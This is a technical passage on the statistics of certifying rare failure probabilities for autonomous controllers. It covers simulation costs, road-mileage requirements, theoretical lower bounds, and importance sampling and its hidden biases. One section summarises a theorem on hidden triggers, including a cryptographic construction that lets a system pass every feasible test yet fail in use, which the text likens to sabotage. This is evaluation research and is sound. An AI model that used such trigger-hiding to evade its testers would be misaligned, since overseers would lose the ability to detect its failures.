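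They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the controller, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 runs in all, the 36 versions without a failure were still tied. Taking the last version would not have been a safe choice either, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. For a reference ranking, the researchers ran every version 160,000 times. This came to 8 million runs and 231 days of processor time, or 2.5 seconds per run. Even then, two versions never failed, and a version that falls once in 110,000 runs would have fallen only once or twice. (The paper's purpose was to present a faster method, which learns from weaker versions of the controller.)

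### One minute per run

Simulating a standing humanoid takes little compute, but a run of the car-racing game in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) takes up to a minute. Each track is generated at random, and the controller sees only the pixels on the screen. The two controllers tested had almost the same average score, 903 and 899. A failure was a score of 150 or less, which happened about 25 times in a million runs for one controller and about 10 times in a million for the other.

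If each run takes one minute, certifying that a racing controller fails less than once in 100,000 runs takes 300,000 minutes, or 208 days on one processor. Measuring a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes 10 million minutes, or 19 years. Detecting that a new version fails half as often as an old one takes 9.4 million minutes for both versions together, or 18 years.

Sinha and colleagues made 2 million runs, or up to 3.8 years of processor time, to get their reference values, and they still describe the remaining uncertainty as non-negligible. The rarer kind of failure would occur about 19 times in that many runs. For a rocket-landing test, whose simulator needs less computation, they were able to make 50 million runs. In the comparison, they gave each method 50,000 to 100,000 runs. With that many, naive Monte Carlo could not distinguish the two racing controllers at very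 low scores, although one fails more than twice as often as the other.

All these times are for a single processor. The runs can proceed in parallel, so 1,000 processors can finish 10 million one-minute runs in a week, but the total computation is still 19 processor-years. Assuming a processor costs 5 US cents per hour, the bill is about $8,300, which would stop few companies. Measuring a failure probability of one in a billion equally well would cost $83 million.

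### What multiplies the bill

A company rarely needs just one evaluation, because the count of clean runs restarts from zero after each change to the software. A team that releases a new racing controller every week and certifies each one to a failure rate of one in 100,000 needs about 30 processor-years of computation each year.

An authority may want a separate limit on the failure probability for each operating condition, because a car that is safe overall may still be dangerous in the rain. Separate limits multiply the processor time again, and with ten conditions the weekly releases need about 300 processor-years per year. If the tester certifies only one overall failure probability, including rain and darkness in the operating distribution adds no runs.

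The number of combinations grows even faster when engineers are still choosing a design. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) examined how well an aircraft's camera system must detect other aircraft. The study varied the field of view and two numbers that describe how detection worsens with distance, which gave 21 × 21 × 8 = 3,528 combinations. With 10,000 simulated encounters for each combination, the total was about 35 million runs. This was enough only because the study used a loose safety limit, counting a design as safe if fewer than 30% of its encounters led to a near mid-air collision.

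With a limit of one in a million, 3 million clean runs per combination would total almost 11 billion. The whole list of approved designs would still not be trustworthy, because each unsafe design would have up to a 5% chance of passing. To be 95% sure that no unsafe design passes, the tester would need about 11 million clean runs per combination, or 39 billion in all. Katz and colleagues used their 35 million runs as a reference for testing methods that share information between similar designs and need far fewer runs.

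Longer runs take more computation but give the controller more chances to fail. If failures occur at a constant rate, doubling the length of a run roughly doubles its failure probability, so the tester needs about half as many runs and the total simulated time stays about the same. Certifying a limit of one failure per million hours takes 3 million simulated hours without a failure, or about 340 years of driving, however the tester divides them up. Run length does matter if all the danger lies in one moment, such as a rocket's touchdown. Simulating the whole flight then takes more computation than simulating the last ten seconds and may not reveal any more failures.

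More detailed simulation also takes longer. *IR-SIM* (2026), a lightweight simulator for mobile robots, computes about 10,000 steps per second for one robot on one processor core. Adding a simulated laser scanner with 64 beams cuts this to about 5,200. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots, slows down as the physics and sensors in each scene require more computation.

### Testing on the road instead

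Road tests do not depend on a simulator, but they need just as much evidence. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a hypothetical car company for which one crash caused by its car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should therefore release the car only if it causes less than one crash per 100 million miles. The paper says that testing this would take 100 million miles or more. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without such a crash.

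The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* calculates how long 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take to provide a comparison with this rate. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

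Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, the robotaxi company that came out of Google's project, says it drives more than 4 million miles per week. The last column of the table shows how long the RAND mileages would take at that pace.

| Claim to show at 95% confidence | Miles needed | 100 cars | At 4 million miles per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
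| Death rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | over 50 years |
| Injury rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 161 million | 7.3 years | 9 months |

(The last two claims also assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.)

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (*Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). That exceeds the 275 million miles in the first row of the table, but 275 million is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes.

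Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Differences this large show up much sooner than the 20% improvements in the table. Tesla's robotaxis have driven much less, just over 10 million miles. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, December 2026) notes that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving. Cars that matched RAND's death rate for human drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering that distance without a death.

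Road mileage also accumulates over many versions of the software. Waymo says it combines results from different releases because splitting them up would reduce statistical power. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. This is the same retesting problem, except that nobody can rerun the old road miles with the new software.

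A large total can also hide a problem in one kind of driving. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several incidents, including one in which three cars entered a closed construction zone. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways for a statistical one.

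### What current simulators can do

Simulators have become much faster since 2018, mainly because they now run thousands of scenes in parallel on one GPU. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares two driving simulators that use simplified car physics. In one second, Nocturne (2022) can advance about 15,000 cars by one time step on 16 processor cores, while GPUDrive (2025) can advance 2.3 million on one GPU.

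Reported simulator speeds are hard to convert into the time an evaluation takes because they often leave out part of the work. *GPUSimBench* (2026) times only the physics, while *Isaac Lab* (2025), a robot simulator, includes the time the controller spends learning. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a ship simulator, computes 9.2 million steps per second on a GPU if it only moves the ships, 1.3 million if it also computes the controller's observations and the scoring, and 57,000 if it also runs a learned controller at every step. The last speed is the relevant one for a safety evaluation, which has to run the controller.

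*SceneFactory-3D* (2026) reports times for whole runs of 66 seconds of driving. With a learned controller and 1,024 scenes at once, a run averages 0.032 seconds on one GPU. With 64 scenes at once, it averages 0.42 seconds, because the smaller batch takes almost as long to finish as the larger one. Naive Monte Carlo can always fill a large batch, since the tester can draw all the disturbances in advance. For a single scene, a GPU may be slower than an ordinary processor. *IR-SIM* needs at least 1.9 milliseconds per step on a GPU in that case, compared with 0.19 milliseconds for one robot on a processor core.

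A slow controller can cancel out the gain. In *SceneFactory-3D*, a run with a conventional planning program on 48 ordinary processors takes 30 seconds, nearly all of it spent on planning. The table below shows how long an evaluation would take at these speeds and at those of the older tests. The times are for one processor in the 2018, 2020 and 2021 tests and one GPU in the 2026 tests, plus 48 processors for the planner.

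| Test | Time per run | Certify one in 100,000 | Certify one in a million | Measure one in a million to 10% | Certify one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, learned controller (2026) | 0.032 s | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 37 days | 3 years |
| Car-following (2021) | 0.4 s | 33 hours | 14 days | 1.3 years | 38 years |
| Standing humanoid (2018) | 2.5 s | 9 days | 87 days | 8 years | 240 years |
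| Driving, planning program (2026) | 30 s | 104 days | 2.9 years | 95 years | 2,900 years |
| Car racing from pixels (2020) | up to 60 s | 208 days | 5.7 years | 190 years | 5,700 years |

For a fast learned controller in a simulator without cameras, certifying that the failure probability is below one in a million is now routine. Certifying that it is below one in a billion is a large but feasible job that takes 11 days on 100 GPUs. Measuring a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 GPU-years.

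Controllers that drive from camera images need a simulator that renders those images, which makes every step slower. Rendering is also moving to GPUs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) presents a simulator that renders camera views for thousands of scenes at once on one GPU. Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate each image from the previous ones. They run a large network for every frame, so they probably belong toward the slow end of the table.

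At 25 miles per hour, a 66-second run covers a little under half a mile, so RAND's 275 million miles correspond to 600 million runs. The learned controller in *SceneFactory-3D* could complete them in about seven months on one GPU. The planning program would need about 570 years. Results from these runs would apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulator matches them.

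## Why every method needs assumptions to do better, and what counts as efficient

Faster simulators shorten an evaluation by reducing the time each query takes. Testers can also make fewer queries by choosing disturbances more cleverly than naive Monte Carlo does. But a tester who knows nothing about where the failures lie still needs about a third as many queries as naive Monte Carlo, even with the best possible strategy. Larger reductions require assumptions about the controller, the simulator or the failures.

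### A failure hidden in one of a million cells

Suppose a controller fails once in a million runs. Divide the space of disturbances into a million cells, all equally likely under the operating distribution, and pick one at random. A run fails if its disturbance lies in that cell, and looks completely normal otherwise. The tester knows all this except which cell was picked, and can choose each disturbance after seeing the earlier results.

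Each clean run rules out one cell. Every result before the first failure is the same, so a list of cells written in advance would work just as well as choosing each cell based on earlier results. A list of $m$ different cells includes the bad one with probability $m$ in a million. In general, $m$ queries find the failure with probability at most $mp$, however the tester chooses them. Ten thousand queries give a 1% chance. A 95% chance takes 950,000 queries, or $0.95/p$, while naive Monte Carlo takes about $3/p$ because it often repeats cells. The best adaptive search therefore reduces the number of queries by only a factor of about three.

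The same limit applies to certification. A useful test must approve a controller that never fails. After $m$ clean runs, the tester can't distinguish that controller from one whose bad cell wasn't queried, and so approves both. Keeping wrongful approvals to 5% again takes $0.95/p$ queries.

Swamy (2008), in *Algorithms for Probabilistically-Constrained Models of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization with Black-Box Distributions*, uses similar reasoning for random sampling, with a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability. Distinguishing a probability of at most $\rho$ from one above $2\rho$, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least $0.74/\rho$ tosses. (Without the proof's generous rounding, the argument gives $1.47/\rho$ for small $\rho$, close to the $1.5/\rho$ that the rule of three gives for a limit of $2\rho$.) So no fixed number of runs can distinguish a controller that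 never fails from one that fails extremely rarely.

Even the factor of three disappears if choosing the next disturbance takes too long. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) compare random testing with a systematic tester that never visits the same cell twice. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tester must spend less than 41 milliseconds per test, including analysis, to cover 90% of the inputs sooner than random testing does. That limit allows for cells of different sizes, and it drops to about 26 milliseconds if the cells are equal.

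### The limit as a theorem

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits of this kind for AI systems in general. The unsafe system misbehaves on a set of inputs, called the trigger, and behaves exactly like a safe system on all others. Trigger inputs make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of the inputs in actual use. For example, a self-driving car that misbehaves in snow might be tested with little snow and then used in a snowy region.

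The first theorem is about passive testers, who draw $m$ inputs at random from the test distribution. Suppose that the unsafe system fails on every trigger input and that neither system fails anywhere else. Then every method of estimating the failure probability in use has, for at least one of the two systems, an average error of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose a car crashes only in snow, but always does so there, and snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of the owner's trips. After 1,000 tests, the formula gives an error of 11 percentage points. But about 90% of the time, none of those tests includes snow, so the results are the same as for a car that never crashes. If the tester then reports a failure probability of zero, the estimate is wrong by 50 points for the car that crashes in snow, and any higher estimate is wrong for the safe car.

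The second theorem allows adaptive testers, who can query any input they like and use earlier results to choose the next one. Here the bound on the error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

For the proof, Srivastava assigns every input a random number between 0 and 1 and puts the input in the trigger set if its number is below $\varepsilon$. The numbers come from a formula that makes any $m$ of them independent, so each new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of landing in the trigger set, whatever the earlier queries returned. If no query lands there, the safe and unsafe systems have given identical answers, and any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. This shows that every tester does badly on average over the randomly built systems. By Yao's principle, for every tester there is some system on which it does badly.

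With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and 125,000 queries, the error is at least 22% of $\varepsilon$. The bound falls to zero at $1/\varepsilon$ queries, so it does not limit testers who can run more queries than that. The construction also implies a stronger result, that $m$ queries all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, exactly as in naive Monte Carlo, because each new query has the same chance of finding a failure. Clever searching therefore does not reduce the number of queries needed when failures are scattered at random instead of filling a whole cell.

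Randomly scattered triggers are, on average, equally common in testing and in use, so $\delta$ does not appear in the second bound. Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common only in use. The trigger works like a lock, and only the environment in which the system is used has the key. Every input in use can then set off the trigger, while no tester with realistic computing power can find one that does. This assumes that standard cryptography is secure and that the tester cannot compute the lock's function. The construction models sabotage better than it models an ordinary design fault.

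A further theorem covers testers who can inspect the system's internals. They have a probe, a classifier that reads the internal state and guesses whether the trigger is active, and they have inputs from actual use. Let $\gamma$ be the probe's quality, from just above 0 for a probe that barely beats guessing to 1 for a perfect one. To estimate the failure probability to within $r$, with a chance $\eta$ of missing by more, it is enough to collect

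$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from use and as many from testing. The number does not depend on how rare the trigger was in the tests. With a perfect probe, an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 39,000 samples of each kind, which would be feasible for the car in the snow. But the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, so an error of one in a million takes about 100 trillion. The theorem is useful for failures that are rare in tests and common in use, but not for failures that are rare in both.

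Srivastava's lower bounds are worst-case results that assume the unsafe system gives no sign of danger outside the trigger set. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. There is evidence that failures in ordinary software cluster. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of nuclear reactor control functions in which almost every fault caused failures in one contiguous region of the input space.

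### Which assumptions help

If failures cluster, so do safe inputs, and it makes sense to test far from inputs that have already passed. Adaptive random testing does this by generating several random candidates and running only the one farthest from all previous tests. In an experiment with 12 numerical programs containing planted errors, this usually found the first failure with 30–50% fewer tests than random testing.

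Chen and colleagues also report a proof that clustering alone cannot reduce the number of tests much further. Even a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, can at best halve the average number of tests. For example, a search through a million cells finds the one bad cell after about 500,000 queries on average, while random sampling takes a million. To reduce the number further, the tester needs an assumption that makes a result in one place informative about distant places.

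Smoothness lets one run rule out crashes for nearby disturbances too. Suppose the smallest gap in the car-following test changes by at most 2 metres when no throttle setting changes by more than one unit. A run with a smallest gap of 8 metres then rules out a crash for every disturbance whose settings are all less than 4 units away. With few variables, one run can clear much of the space. A cleared region half as wide as the space in every direction covers a quarter of it with two variables, but only one part in 32,768 with 15.

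A grid with ten points per variable has the same problem. It takes 100 queries with two variables, 10 million with seven, and, as calculated earlier, $10^{15}$ with the 15 variables of the car-following test. With seven variables, it already takes more queries than naive Monte Carlo needs to certify a limit of one in a million.

Ten points per variable may also be too coarse. In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021) determine how much a tester can gain from smoothness, meaning here a known limit on how fast the safety score can change. They also assume that the score does not level off near the failure threshold. Their algorithm divides the space into cubes, runs the simulator at the centre of each, and uses the limit to label each cube as safe, failing or undecided. It then splits the undecided cubes and repeats. The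 total probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on $p$, and adding the undecided cubes gives an upper bound.

With one variable, the gap between the two bounds shrinks exponentially with the number of queries $n$. With $d \geq 2$ variables, it is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. Ignoring constant factors, guaranteeing a gap of one in a million takes a million queries with two variables and a trillion with three. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the edge of the failure region lies where disturbances are common. The algorithm can do much better when the edge lies far into the tail of the distribution.

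No algorithm can improve on these rates under the same assumptions. The proof again places failures in cells that contain no queries. Bernard and colleagues start with a system whose failure probability is zero but whose score just reaches the threshold along one face of the space. They line that face with $2n$ small cubes. After $n$ queries, at least $n$ of the cubes contain no query. Adding a small bump to the score inside each of these empty cubes creates a pocket of failures. Every query still returns the same result, and the score still changes at a limited rate, but the failure probability is now at least a constant times $n^{-1/(d-1)}$.

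The number of function values needed to compute an integral to a small fixed error can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for functions with several continuous derivatives, as Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012) prove in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*. Naive Monte Carlo avoids this growth because its error bound is probabilistic rather than guaranteed.

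Other kinds of structure can save far more queries. If the safety score falls gradually towards failure, the tester can use near misses to direct the search, as in multilevel splitting. If the failure region has a known shape that also limits where it can be, one run can determine the outcome of many others. For example, Arief and colleagues assume that any disturbance more extreme than one that causes a crash also causes a crash, so if a run doesn't crash, no milder disturbance would cause a crash either. They describe the car-following test as close to having this property. If weaker versions of the controller fail in similar ways, the tester can learn from their more frequent failures. And if the tester can read the controller's internals, they may be able to prove part of the space safe and sample only the rest.

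Any of these assumptions can be false. If a controller fails only when an internal counter overflows, there may be no near misses beforehand, and earlier versions may not have the fault. Most methods also require control over the disturbances. For instance, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) assumes that the tester knows the input distribution and can change it.

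### What counts as efficient

Let $Z$ be the number that one run contributes to the estimate, so that $Z$ averages $p$. It is always 0 or 1 in naive Monte Carlo, but other methods may use fractions. The earlier formula for the number of runs that give a relative error of $\varepsilon$ then becomes

$$n=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{p^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With naive Monte Carlo, the first factor is about $1/p$. A method is *efficient* if the number of queries it needs for a fixed relative error grows only polynomially in $\log(1/p)$.

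Arief and colleagues call a guarantee of this an *efficiency certificate*. An estimator has one if, for any chosen relative error and confidence level, it reaches both with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in $\log(1/p)$. (They use "relative error" for the ratio $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/p^2$, which is the square of a single run's relative error as defined here.)

The table compares naive Monte Carlo with two hypothetical efficient methods, for a relative error of 10%. The ratio $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/p^2$ equals $\ln(1/p)$ for the first efficient method and $(\ln(1/p))^2$ for the second.

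| $p$ | Naive Monte Carlo | Ratio $\ln(1/p)$ | Ratio $[\ln(1/p)]^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 100,000 | 690 | 4,800 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1 million | 920 | 8,500 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 million | 1,150 | 13,300 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 1,380 | 19,100 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 1 billion | 1,610 | 26,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 10 billion | 1,840 | 33,900 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 100 billion | 2,070 | 42,900 |

Between the first row and the last, the cost of naive Monte Carlo grows a millionfold, while the other two grow threefold and ninefold.

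The definition of efficiency covers how the number of queries grows as failures become rarer, and it ignores constant factors. If the second method needed 100 times as many queries as the table shows, it would still be efficient, but at a failure probability of one in a thousand it would take 480,000 queries, almost five times as many as naive Monte Carlo. At one in a million it would take 1.9 million, far fewer than naive Monte Carlo. Efficiency is also defined for a method applied to a series of increasingly safe controllers, such as the car-following controller with stronger and stronger brakes. A single controller has only one failure probability, so a proof of efficiency does not give the number of queries for that controller.

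There are several versions of the definition. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, use a common one, asymptotic efficiency, which requires that

$$\frac{\log E[Z^2]}{\log p}\to 2\qquad\text{as }p\to 0.$$

The average of $Z^2$ is at least $p^2$, so 2 is the highest possible limit. Naive Monte Carlo reaches only 1, because its $Z^2$ averages $p$. Asymptotic efficiency is slightly looser than the polynomial definition, since it allows the number of queries to grow at any rate slower than every power of $1/p$. Bounded relative error is a stricter standard that requires $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/p^2$ to stay below a constant, so the number of queries stays bounded however rare failures become.

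Bai and colleagues argue that variance can be too strict a test. Suppose the failures lie in two regions, one much more likely than the other, and a method concentrates on the more likely one. A run that lands in the other region might contribute an enormous $Z$, which makes the variance large even if such a run would almost never occur in a real experiment. They propose *probabilistic efficiency*, which requires the estimate to be close to $p$ with high probability after a moderate number of runs. They recommend it as a complement to the older standards when finding every important failure region takes too much computation, but warn that it risks underestimating $p$.

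No method can be efficient for every black box. When the failure probability is one in a billion, 2,070 queries have at most about a two-in-a-million chance of finding the hidden cell. An efficiency certificate therefore depends on assumptions about the failures. Arief and colleagues also define a relaxed certificate, which guarantees only that the estimate will not be much too low. A method that always reported a failure probability of 1 would satisfy it without any queries, so the tester also has to check how tight the bound is.

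### Counting the queries spent on learning

Most methods that beat naive Monte Carlo first learn where failures are likely and then measure how likely they are. A fair query count includes both stages. In the example with a million cells, a tester who already knows the bad cell needs only one query to confirm it. Nearly all of the queries go to the search, so a count that left it out would make any method seem to need almost none.

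In one test problem with two variables, Arief and colleagues use 30,000 samples. They use the first 10,000 to train a neural network to recognise the failure region, and the other 20,000 to estimate the region's probability. The second stage uses the trained network, instead of running the system, to predict whether each sample fails, so all the queries are made in the first stage.

Suppose a tester uses a million queries to learn where a controller fails and another thousand to measure a failure probability of one in a million to within 10%. Naive Monte Carlo would take 100 million queries, so this method needs about 100 times fewer. Counting only the second stage would give a factor of 100,000. The total should also include queries used for tuning the method and for failed attempts. If the same learning stage serves several versions of the controller, the tester can divide that stage's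 queries among them, but only if the failures stay in roughly the same place after each update.

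## Importance sampling and its hidden errors

A tester who suspects that a car crashes in snow can use importance sampling, which means simulating snow more often than it falls and giving each snowy crash less weight. If one run in ten is snowy instead of one in a thousand, each snowy crash should count as a hundredth of a crash. This method can replace 100 million queries with a few hundred if the tester chooses the disturbances well. A poor choice can lead to an estimate that is half the true failure probability or less, and the results may not show that anything is wrong.

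### How the weights work

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability density of a disturbance $x$ under the operating distribution. The tester draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from a different density $q$, the proposal distribution, runs the simulator on each, and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1[S(X_i)<\tau],\qquad w(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A disturbance that $q$ produces a hundred times too often gets a weight of one hundredth. The average of one term is

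$$\int w(x)\,\mathbf 1[S(x)<\tau]\,q(x)\,dx=\int \mathbf 1[S(x)<\tau]\,\pi(x)\,dx=p,$$

because $q$ cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any proposal that can produce every possible failure. Its error, however, depends enormously on which proposal the tester picks.

If the same disturbance always leads to the same outcome, the best proposal is the operating distribution restricted to failures:

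$$q^*(x)=\frac{\pi(x)\,\mathbf 1[S(x)<\tau]}{p}.$$

Every disturbance drawn from $q^*$ causes a failure and has weight $\pi(x)/q^*(x)=p$, so a single query gives the exact failure probability. But to write down $q^*$, the tester has to know which disturbances cause failures and the value of $p$, which the test is meant to find. Practical methods try to approximate $q^*$ with a limited number of queries.

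### From 100 million queries to 540

Suppose the only disturbance is a gust of crosswind, described by one standard normal number that is positive for wind from the left. The car leaves its lane if this number is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 100 million queries to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

The tester now draws gusts from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4.75. Half of the runs fail. The weight of a gust $x$ is $\exp(-4.75x+4.75^2/2)$, which is about 0.000013 at 4.75 and a hundred times smaller at 5.75. Let $Z$ again be the contribution of one run and let $\bar\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $t$. With the threshold and the centre both at $\gamma$,

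$$E[Z^2]=e^{\gamma^2}\,\bar\Phi(2\gamma).$$

For $\gamma=4.75$, the ratio $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/p^2$ comes to 5.4, so a relative error of 10% takes about 540 queries.

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, ran nearly the same test. They estimated the probability that the average of ten standard normal numbers exceeds 1.5, which equals the probability that a single standard normal number exceeds 4.74. They repeated each method 1,000 times, with a million runs per repetition. The spread of their results implies that a 10% error requires about 520 runs with the shifted distribution and 100 million with naive Monte Carlo. When they raised the limit to 2, the probability fell to about one in 8 billion. All 1,000 naive estimates were then zero, while importance sampling would have needed about 700 runs for a 10% error.

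### A failure region that the sampler never visits

Now suppose the car has another fault that makes it leave its lane when the gust is below −4.75, a strong wind from the right. The true failure probability doubles to about two in a million. The tester doesn't know about the new fault and keeps drawing gusts centred at 4.75.

The chance that one of these draws falls below −4.75 is about $10^{-21}$. At a billion runs per second, the first such draw would take about 30,000 years to appear. After 540 runs, the tester has about 270 failures, all caused by wind from the left, and reports a failure probability of one in a million, which is half the true value, with an error of 10%. By 54,000 runs, the reported error has fallen to 1%, but the estimate is the same.

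The estimator is still unbiased, but only because of draws so rare that no tester will see them. A gust below −4.75 has a weight of at least $5\times10^{14}$, so if one turned up among 540 runs, the estimated probability would be more than 900 billion. With such draws included, the true ratio $\operatorname{Var}(Z)/p^2$ is about $8\times10^{20}$, so a relative error of 10% would take almost $10^{23}$ queries, compared with 49 million for naive Monte Carlo.

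Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, failures lie above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, with $k$ between 0 and 3, and the tester samples only around $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate will almost certainly be close to the probability of the region above $\gamma$ alone. The estimate can miss much more than half of the true probability. If the second fault in the gust example set in at −4, the true probability would be about 33 in a million, and the tester would still report one in a million.

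The theorem also bounds the error that the tester would calculate from the data, but the bound is so loose that it holds for any set of runs with at least one failure. The direct calculation for the gusts is more informative, because it shows that the tester would calculate an error of 10% whether or not the second fault exists.

Other checks on the same data do little better. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) call it "fundamentally flawed" to judge convergence by the estimated variance in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a number of runs at which the estimated variance will probably be below the tolerance, however wrong the estimate still is. This number is the same for every suitably scaled problem. For a tolerance of 0.1, their proof gives a number with 304 digits, so the result is theoretical. They suggest checking the largest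 weight as a share of the total instead, since an estimate that rests on one run is unreliable. But they also describe a case where this check fails because a single important point is hidden among many ordinary ones. Similarly, in the gust example, the largest weight of any failing run is under 1% of the total after about 1,300 runs, and the estimate is still half of what it should be.

*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) proves error bounds for a setting in which draws with extreme weights are so unlikely that they cause no problems in practice. Such draws are just as unlikely in the gust example. Whether they cause problems depends on how much of the failure probability lies in regions the sampler doesn't reach, and the tester can't learn that from the draws.

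### The cross-entropy method

In the gust example, the tester knew where to centre the proposal. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed for rare-event simulation, learns this from the simulator. It works as follows:

1. Choose a family of proposals, such as all normal distributions with a spread of 1, and start with the operating distribution.
2. Draw, say, 1,000 disturbances from the current proposal, run the simulator on each, and rank the runs by safety score.
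3. Keep the most dangerous 10%. The mildest score among them becomes a temporary threshold, unless it is already past the real one, in which case use the real one.
4. Weight the kept runs by $\pi/q$ and find the member of the family that fits them best.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new proposal. Once the temporary threshold has reached the real one, make a fresh set of runs and compute the weighted estimate.

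"Fits best" in step 4 means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal for the temporary threshold. This divergence is the average of $\ln(q^*/q)$ over draws from $q^*$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In practice, the method picks the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1[S(X_i)\le\tau_k]\,\ln q_\theta(X_i),$$

where $\tau_k$ is the temporary threshold in round $k$. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the solution is just the weighted average of the kept disturbances.

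With a single fault at 4.75, and ignoring sampling noise, the method moves the centre like this:

| Round | Gusts kept | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | above 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | above 4.75 | 4.94 |

Learning the proposal takes 4,000 queries. The final proposal is as good as one centred at 4.75, so another 540 queries are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%.

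The result depends on the family of proposals. If the family has one peak and the failures lie in two places, the method may settle on one of them. A family that is too flexible can also cause trouble. If the tester lets the method fit the spread as well, it will choose about 0.19, because nearly all gusts above 4.75 are only slightly above it. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example in which a normal proposal with half the variance of the operating distribution already makes the variance of the estimate infinite, and the much narrower gust proposal does the same. The effect here is small because the gusts it rarely reaches, those above about 5.5, account for only 2% of the failures. *Beyond exponential tilting* also points out that importance sampling systematically underestimates when there are too few samples, because the draws that carry most of the weight have not come up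 yet.

Close agreement between repetitions of the whole procedure does not show that the estimate is accurate. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, tested an improved cross-entropy method on a problem with two variables and three failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. In the hardest version, 50 independent repetitions varied by only about 7%, but their average was 24% away from the true value. Gao and Karniadakis's own method starts with a heavy-tailed proposal, which produces extreme disturbances more often, and gradually shifts to a narrower one. Its repetitions varied by 15%, but their average was only 8% off, so choosing the method with the smaller spread would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

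### Why many variables make the weights unstable

When the variables are independent, the weight of a run is a product with one factor per variable. In the test with ten normally distributed variables, this did no harm because the researchers knew exactly how far to shift each of them. A method that must learn the shifts from data will get each one slightly wrong, and the errors multiply.

Suppose a disturbance has 500 variables, most of which have nothing to do with crashes. The tester fits a normal proposal to the 50 most dangerous runs. For each irrelevant variable, the average of those 50 runs will differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{50}=0.14$ standard deviations. A shift of $\delta$ in one irrelevant variable multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{\delta^2}$, which is about 1.02 here. Over 500 variables, these factors multiply to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

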